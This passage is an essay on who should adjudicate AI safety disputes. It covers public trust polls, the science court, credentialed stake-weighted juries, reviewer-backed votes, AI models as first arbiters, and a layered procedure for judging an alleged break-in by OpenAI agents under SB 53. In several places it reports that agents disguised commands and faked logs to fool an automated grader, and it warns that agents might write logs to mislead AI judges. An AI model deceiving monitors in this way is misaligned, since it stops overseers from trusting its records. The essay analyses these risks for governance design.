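Experts are the most popular choice whenever they are an option. But support for experts, the government and companies was much lower when people were asked whom they trusted to make decisions than when asked who should run tests. Someone may want an expert to measure a model's abilities without wanting that expert to decide whether society should accept the risk.

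People who prefer the government to a company may still not trust the government. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll in which Americans had little confidence in either party to manage AI.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls on AI, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults about who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. In the results, published as *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents' top three choices were international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations. Technology companies came fourth. Respondents had first read that critics warned of "extreme risks", which may have lowered the companies' ranking. Even so, the people who knew least about what AI can do ranked the companies first.

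Many people have no firm view of whom to trust. In Verasight's survey, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to say whom they trusted to judge the model. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) asked 2,000 adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI, and the most common answer was "none of the above". In Just Capital's August 2026 survey, *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, a fifth were unsure who should monitor AI safety. In the same survey, 18% of all respondents chose an industry coalition, compared with 29% of those who used AI every day. With opinions this unsettled, a new adjudicator's first few rulings could strongly affect its reputation.

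Party differences are small so far. Verasight found that 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans wanted the government to have the final say. A survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI was not a polarized issue, but that the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. If a panel of scientists made a few controversial rulings, the partisan gap that Martel and colleagues found could appear on AI issues too.

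Pollsters have said much less about courts, random juries and stake-weighted votes. In Anthropic's survey, 47% put legal liability for AI companies among their top three ways to make sure AI benefits humanity, the largest share for any action. Courts would have to enforce that liability, and confidence in US courts is low. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the Supreme Court and 17% in the criminal justice system, compared with 20% in large technology companies. But a lawsuit over an AI model would usually begin in a civil trial court, which people may see differently.

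The closest evidence on stake-weighted votes comes from a survey question about prediction markets. Verasight found that 53% of adults thought companies such as Polymarket did more harm than good, and 10% thought the reverse. Casinos got similar answers, so people may have been thinking of gambling rather than how Polymarket settles disputes. Complaints from traders who lost bets are no better as evidence, because people who lose money complain about almost any procedure. Most people would probably dislike token holders ruling on AI safety, since the voters would be neither representative nor tested for knowledge. Researchers could check this cheaply by adding a stake-weighted vote to Martel and colleagues' list.

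Nearly all of these results come from the United States. According to Stanford HAI (2026), people's trust in their own government to regulate AI is highest in Southeast Asia and lowest in the United States. Americans and people elsewhere could therefore accept different adjudicators.

### From misleading posts to dangerous models

The moderation experiments are most relevant to judging incidents, because deciding whether the Hugging Face break-in met California's definition is a little like deciding whether a post breaks Facebook's rules. Pan and colleagues note that they studied how people view the enforcement of rules, not the writing of them, so their results are a weaker guide to who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Martel and colleagues add that people may judge a government body differently from a private company's moderators.

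Mistakes in AI safety could also be much harder to correct. Facebook can restore a post it removed by mistake, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they have spread across the internet. This risk might make people want the most skilled judges, or it might make them insist on a say because they would bear the consequences. Neither experiment varied how much harm a mistake would do, so there is little basis for predicting which reaction would be stronger.

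The choice of adjudicator could matter more when the evidence is secret. Participants in Pan and colleagues' study could read each post and decide for themselves whether Facebook should remove it. Hardly anyone can read an AI agent's logs, and people with no opinion on a ruling would have to judge the adjudicator by who it was and how it decided. This might change quickly if politicians took sides, since people could then form an opinion on the ruling without seeing any evidence.

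Secrecy also makes it harder for an adjudicator to explain its rulings, and explanation is one of the main ways to win over people who dislike them. For example, after Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November 2026 assessment, a reader who disagreed with METR had little besides its reputation to judge it by.

Public acceptance might not be enough, because a developer that rejects an adjudicator's authority can go to court or stop cooperating. Neither experiment measured the views of the companies or users directly affected by a decision. A random jury might be popular with the public but unacceptable to a developer that doubted whether the jurors understood its technology. The developer might accept a panel of its former colleagues, but the public might not.

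Goodwill toward an adjudicator is also a poor guide to its accuracy when errors take years to appear. Users often notice when a platform wrongly removes their posts, so a careless moderator soon attracts complaints. If a panel wrongly cleared a dangerous AI model, the public might keep trusting the panel until the model caused serious harm.

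## How the adjudicators can be combined

A dispute like the one over the Hugging Face break-in involves several questions, and no adjudicator handles all of them well. Organizers could give each question to a different adjudicator. They could also require credentials from jurors who put up money, or let a cheap adjudicator rule first and send contested cases to a more careful one. Any of these arrangements could work better than a single adjudicator, but each gives new power to whoever writes the questions, issues the credentials or hears the appeals.

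### The science court

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution in which scientists would rule on the disputed facts behind a public controversy and leave the policy to politicians. Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, recalls that a journalist's snide article gave it the name "science court" in 1976. Allan Mazur, a sociologist, had arrived at much the same idea on his own. That year both men served on a task force for President Gerald Ford's administration, which settled on roughly this procedure:

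1. Experts on each side list the factual claims they rely on.
2. Each side says which of the other's claims it accepts, which produces a list of agreed facts.
3. The two sides argue over the remaining claims before a panel of scientists who have no connection with the issue.
4. The panel reports which claims hold up and which nobody can settle yet.
5. Public officials decide what to do.

In *Science Court Experiment*, Kantrowitz (1977) says that the panel of scientists would not recommend a policy. In Mazur's example, the scientists might decide whether a dose of radiation would cause a certain number of cancers, but not how many cancers society should accept in exchange for electricity.

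About 250 people attended a meeting about the plan in Leesburg, Virginia. The anthropologist Margaret Mead came as the plan's best-known critic but ended up endorsing a trial. By January 1977 the leaders of the major scientific societies had also endorsed one. Jimmy Carter became president that month, but his administration had other priorities, and the full experiment never took place.

Mazur did try the early steps in a dispute over whether high-voltage power lines endangered health. He asked two scientists who believed they did to list their claims, and sent the list to their opponents, who called it vague and untestable. The two revised it, and their opponents generally thought the new version much better. In their three years in the controversy, the two sides had testified at the same hearings but had never compared their positions point by point.

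Kantrowitz ran similar hearings at universities, on subjects such as the chemical leak at Love Canal and the "Star Wars" missile defense system. In all these hearings, nobody could settle the remaining disputes with the existing data. Mazur concluded that the panel of judges was unnecessary, and that a referee could help the two sides write down where they agreed and where they didn't.

A list like that would help in an AI dispute, but dropping the judges would probably be a mistake. The data on power lines did not exist, but the data on an AI agent's behavior may be in the developer's logs. An adjudicator who could demand the logs might answer questions that a referee would have to leave open.

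Mazur also noticed that the side losing the policy fight always wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be prodded. After California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold, OpenAI would have had little reason to volunteer for a science court. Participation in AI disputes would probably have to be required by law.

### Do facts and values separate?

In 1993 a report by Vice President Al Gore dismissed the science court as an option for US regulators because it was "doubtful that scientific and policy issues can be separated" (quoted in Kantrowitz, 1995, *The Separation of Facts and Values*). The report added that people often define the problem itself in subjective and political ways.

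Kantrowitz replied that "you can better separate facts and values if you try". He thought officials had a motive not to try, since anyone who controls both the facts and the policy can distort the facts to suit the policy. Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981), in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, argued more modestly that only blatant value judgments need to be removed, because values that every side shares, or that are too subtle to affect the decision, do no harm. Marino and Becker were the two scientists who had warned about the power lines, so at least one side of that dispute thought the separation had worked.

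This reply is convincing for a question like whether OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers. It is less convincing for SB 53's clause on deception, which depends on whether catastrophic risk has "materially increased". Someone who fears an AI catastrophe and someone who fears delaying medical research would set different thresholds for "materially" because their values differ in obvious ways.

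A careful drafter could ask the scientists how much the annual probability of a catastrophe had risen, and let someone else decide whether the increase was material. The scientists could then answer without bringing in their own values, but the question would still depend on the legislature's value judgment about which harms count as a catastrophe. SB 53 defines the term by casualties and property damage, so the theft of millions of people's private messages might not count.

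The scientists might also report that the risk is unknown. That answer favors the developer if the law treats an unknown risk as acceptable, or the critics if the developer has to prove safety. Lawmakers would have to choose between these rules before the scientists began.

### Credentials for jurors who put up money

Accord, the arbitration system that draws jurors by stake, also lets the creator of a court require jurors to hold a credential. The creator picks a type of credential and a list of approved issuers, such as professional societies, and cannot change this requirement later. When someone joins the jury pool, and again before she takes a seat, Accord checks that her credential comes from an approved issuer, belongs to her account and has not expired. Schuh gives the example of a pool for licensed dentists, where a cryptographic proof would let a juror show that she has a license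 without revealing who she is.

Better jurors can improve rulings more than appeals can. Schuh calculates that if jurors err independently and are each right 55% of the time, a panel of three is right 57% of the time, and a panel of 31, reached after three appeals, is right 71% of the time. If jurors are each right 90% of the time, the first panel of three is right 97% of the time.

The drawback is that everyone has to trust the issuer. Schuh writes that this trust assumption "moves but does not shrink". A careless issuer would admit unqualified jurors, a biased one could shut out honest people, and if an issuer closed, the pool would slowly empty as credentials expired. Schuh argues that a failing issuer could stop a court from working but could not cause a wrong ruling, because it has no role once a case begins. That seems too generous, because an issuer that certified only people friendly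 to AI developers could influence every ruling without taking part in any case.

Credentials can also make capture easier by shrinking the pool. Suppose a developer's allies hold 10% of the stake in an open pool, which gives them about a 3% chance of a majority on a panel of three. If the court then requires a credential that excludes the holders of 75% of the stake but none of the allies, the allies hold 40% of what remains, and their chance of a majority rises to 35%. This could easily happen in AI, because so many of the people who would qualify work for developers.

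The credential could also require that a juror has had no income from a developer for two years. The issuer would then have to investigate jurors' finances as well as their knowledge, which is much harder than checking a dentist's license. Schuh acknowledges that a credential makes jurors more competent but not more independent.

### A vote with a reviewer above it

In UMA, nobody can overrule the token holders. Liu and colleagues propose a system with a trusted reviewer above the vote:

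1. Someone challenges a proposed answer, as in UMA.
2. The system estimates how much anyone could gain from a false ruling, and from that how much stake the vote needs to be secure.
3. It announces a reward, and voters commit their stake. If the system could never raise enough, the case can go straight to the reviewer.
4. Voters check the evidence and vote. Bets pay out as soon as the result is certain.
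5. The stake behind the winning answer stays locked for a while. During that time, anyone can put down a deposit and ask for a review.
6. If the reviewer finds that voters backed a false answer, they lose their stake and their reward, and the stake compensates the people they harmed.

Many UMA votes are about premature proposals, and reviewing them would waste a trusted reviewer's time. The reviewer sees only appealed cases, but the possibility of an appeal gives every voter a reason to be careful.

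Liu and colleagues tested whether the rewards would be affordable. They took 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets, used the money at risk in each as the possible gain from a false ruling, and combined this with records of what UMA's voters had staked at the time. For each market they ran 1,000 simulations with different costs of checking the answer. Apart from the few markets that UMA's stake could not secure, the rewards needed to attract enough voters were small:

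| Average cost of checking an answer | Total reward that was enough for 99% of markets |
|---|---|
| $0.20 | About $20 |
| $1 | About $120 |
| $4 | About $480 |

One forfeited UMA deposit of $750 would cover any of these. The rewards are low partly because one or a few large holders can often supply all the stake a market needs. That is efficient, but it means very few people might examine the evidence.

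The simulation does not measure how often the rulings would be correct, because in the model anyone who pays the cost of checking learns the right answer, someone always appeals a false ruling, and the reviewer never makes a mistake. The reward rises in proportion to the cost of checking. If each voter in an AI dispute needed a week to read an agent's logs, at $100 an hour, the $480 reward would become about $480,000.

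### Who could review AI cases?

For AI, the reviewer would need access to developers' evidence, the skill to understand it, independence from the developers and the power to enforce a ruling. No existing body has all four. METR depends on developers' consent, courts are slow, and California's Office of Emergency Services relies mostly on what developers report.

The EU's AI Office probably comes closest because it has legal powers over developers. Its small evaluation unit would need help from outside experts, who would need protection from the developers they were judging. The reviewer would also need the power to reverse a ruling, and Liu and colleagues do not give their reviewer that power.

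Such a body may not need a vote to give a first ruling on each case. OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control to California, and a competent office could examine that many cases itself. A cheap first ruling would become useful if lawmakers required every developer to report near misses too, which might produce thousands of cases a year.

### AI models as the first adjudicator

The cheap first ruling could also come from AI models. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket markets that had since been settled. Each model could search the web and answered every question three times, and its most common answer counted. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, matched the final ruling in 232 cases (90%), and the worst matched it in 71%.

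These figures measure agreement with the final ruling, not accuracy, so a model that repeated one of UMA's mistakes would have gained a point. Some of the 259 cases were probably easy. Wen and colleagues included any settled market with at least one challenge, so some may never have gone to a vote. They told the models to search only for information from before the ruling, but a model that ignored this instruction could have found the ruling itself.

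The models were much worse at predicting which markets people would dispute. Given the rules of 1,098 markets, half of them disputed, the best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An organizer therefore can't sort easy cases from hard ones just by having a model read the rules in advance.

Disagreement between models works much better as a warning. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* tested three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, on 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already settled. All three received the same news articles and other sources. Each model was correct 81% to 82% of the time, and the majority answer was correct 83% of the time.

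| How the three models answered | Share of questions | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| All agreed, with high confidence | 47% | 98% |
| All agreed, with lower confidence | 35% | 75% |
| They split two to one | 18% | 58% |

The study recommends accepting only the unanimous, confident answers and sending the rest to people. It set the cutoff for high confidence using the same questions it scored, so the result might be slightly worse on new questions.

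If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 91% of the time, by Condorcet's formula. But the models tended to be wrong on the same questions. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77% of the time. One question was whether a stock index had passed a certain level. It had, but the articles were all forecasts written beforehand, and all three models answered no because no article confirmed it. The same mistake would be dangerous with AI incidents. In mid-July 2026, three models searching the news could easily have agreed that OpenAI's agents had nothing to do with the Hugging Face attack.

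In a second version of the test, the models read one another's reasoning before giving a final answer, and accuracy fell to 76%. Most of the drop must come from some difference between the two versions other than the discussion, although the study attributes it to persuasive but wrong arguments. The models changed only 88 answers after the discussion, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, and accuracy was already lower before it. Even the unanimous answers were right only 80% of the time at that point, compared with 88% in the first version. The result is therefore weak evidence against letting models deliberate.

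All the models in these two studies are more than a year old, and current ones would probably do better. But no model can use a log that the developer has not released.

People could also challenge a model's ruling. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, propose a market for questions that no outside event will settle, such as which AI model is best at a task. Traders submit test questions as evidence, and an AI judge decides which ones to admit. Anyone who thinks the judge is wrong can stake money to bid for the right to challenge it. The winning bidder writes a counterargument, the same judge decides again, and the bidder loses the stake if the ruling doesn't change. Hossain and colleagues concede that the judge remains "a centralized point of failure". An appeal to the same judge can correct an oversight, but it offers little protection against a bias, and people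 who point out the bias can lose their stake.

### When a model judges its maker

Neither test measured whether a model favors the company that built it. If one of OpenAI's models ruled on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI would control the judge's training and could update it at any time. Even an honest company might train a model on documents that presented its own safety work favorably. A party with access to the judge could also try thousands of versions of its argument on a copy until one succeeded, which is impossible with a human judge.

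A competitor's model would have a different conflict of interest, because its maker might gain from a harsh ruling against OpenAI or might prefer a lenient definition of an incident that it could later use itself. Mixing models from several companies would reduce the bias toward harshness more than the bias toward leniency. The overlap between the errors of DeepSeek's and Meta's models suggests that the mixed models' mistakes would still not be independent.

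Another danger is that future AI agents might write their logs to mislead an AI judge. Some agents in the July attack disguised their commands because they expected an automated grader to read them. A judge built on the same model as the agents might be especially likely to find their explanations reasonable.

Organizers could test for some of these problems. They could change the developer's name in otherwise identical case files and see whether the ruling changed, or plant altered logs among real ones. Choosing the model by lot after both sides had submitted their evidence would make rehearsal harder. People should also check a random sample of the unanimous rulings, since nobody would otherwise look at them.

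### Was the break-in reportable?

Suppose California used a layered procedure to decide whether the Hugging Face break-in was a critical safety incident under SB 53. The state has no such procedure, and the times here are rough guesses.

| Step | Who decides | Evidence | Time | Where capture could enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the questions | State officials, after hearing both sides | The law, the developer's account, outside complaints | 1 week | Wording that leaves out the clause on deception |
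| Settle the easy ones | Three AI models from different companies | Published investigations | 1 day, plus 2 weeks for objections | A public record that the developer has edited, or a model that it built |
| Interpret the law | An administrative judge | The test plan and sworn statements | 1 month | Much better lawyers on one side |
| Estimate the risk | Experts with a credential and no recent income from a developer | Logs that the state orders the developer to hand over | 2 months | The issuer of the credential, or gaps in the logs |
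| Decide whether the increase is material | A random jury | The experts' estimates, including dissents | 2 months | The briefing, and who volunteers |

The procedure has no stake-weighted vote, because token holders can't see the logs and AI models can check published facts more cheaply. The stake in UMA might still be large enough to deter someone from manipulating a vote if they only wanted to avoid SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million.

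The AI models could quickly rule out every part of SB 53's definition except the clause on deception, on which they might well disagree. The agents faked parts of their logs to fool a grader that apparently did not exist, and it is unclear whether the law covers deception aimed at imagined monitoring.

The judge would decide that point and whether the law's exclusion for certain evaluations covered OpenAI's hacking test. If OpenAI won on either question, the case would end before anyone had paid for experts or a jury, which is a good reason to decide the legal questions early.

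If OpenAI lost on both, the experts would use the episode to estimate how much catastrophic risk had risen. They might say that the annual probability had gone from 0.2% to 0.5%, with a wide range around both figures. The jury would decide whether such an increase was material. Ideally, a jury would set the threshold for a material increase in advance, for all developers, because jurors who already know the case may choose a threshold to get the result they want.

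All this would take nearly six months, and an appeal to a court could add a year or more, but SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report. The state could solve this by requiring a provisional report whenever the classification is in doubt and settling it afterward. Liu and colleagues also put the review last, but in their system the disputed ruling takes effect during the review. In a safety dispute, the more cautious answer should apply until the review is over.

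A less obvious drawback of splitting the decision between adjudicators is that the procedure can miss reportable incidents. To classify the break-in as reportable, they would have to rule against OpenAI on all three conditions: the deception, the exclusion and the increase in risk. If each finding is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the procedure would recognize a reportable incident only 73% of the time. It would wrongly classify an event that failed just one condition as reportable only about 8% of the time.

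The procedure therefore favors the developer even if every adjudicator is honest, and a dishonest developer would need to capture only one of them. The state could reduce the bias by automatically reviewing every finding in the developer's favor. If the reviews corrected half of the mistaken findings, the procedure would recognize 86% of reportable incidents. Developers would probably have to file some unnecessary reports as a result.
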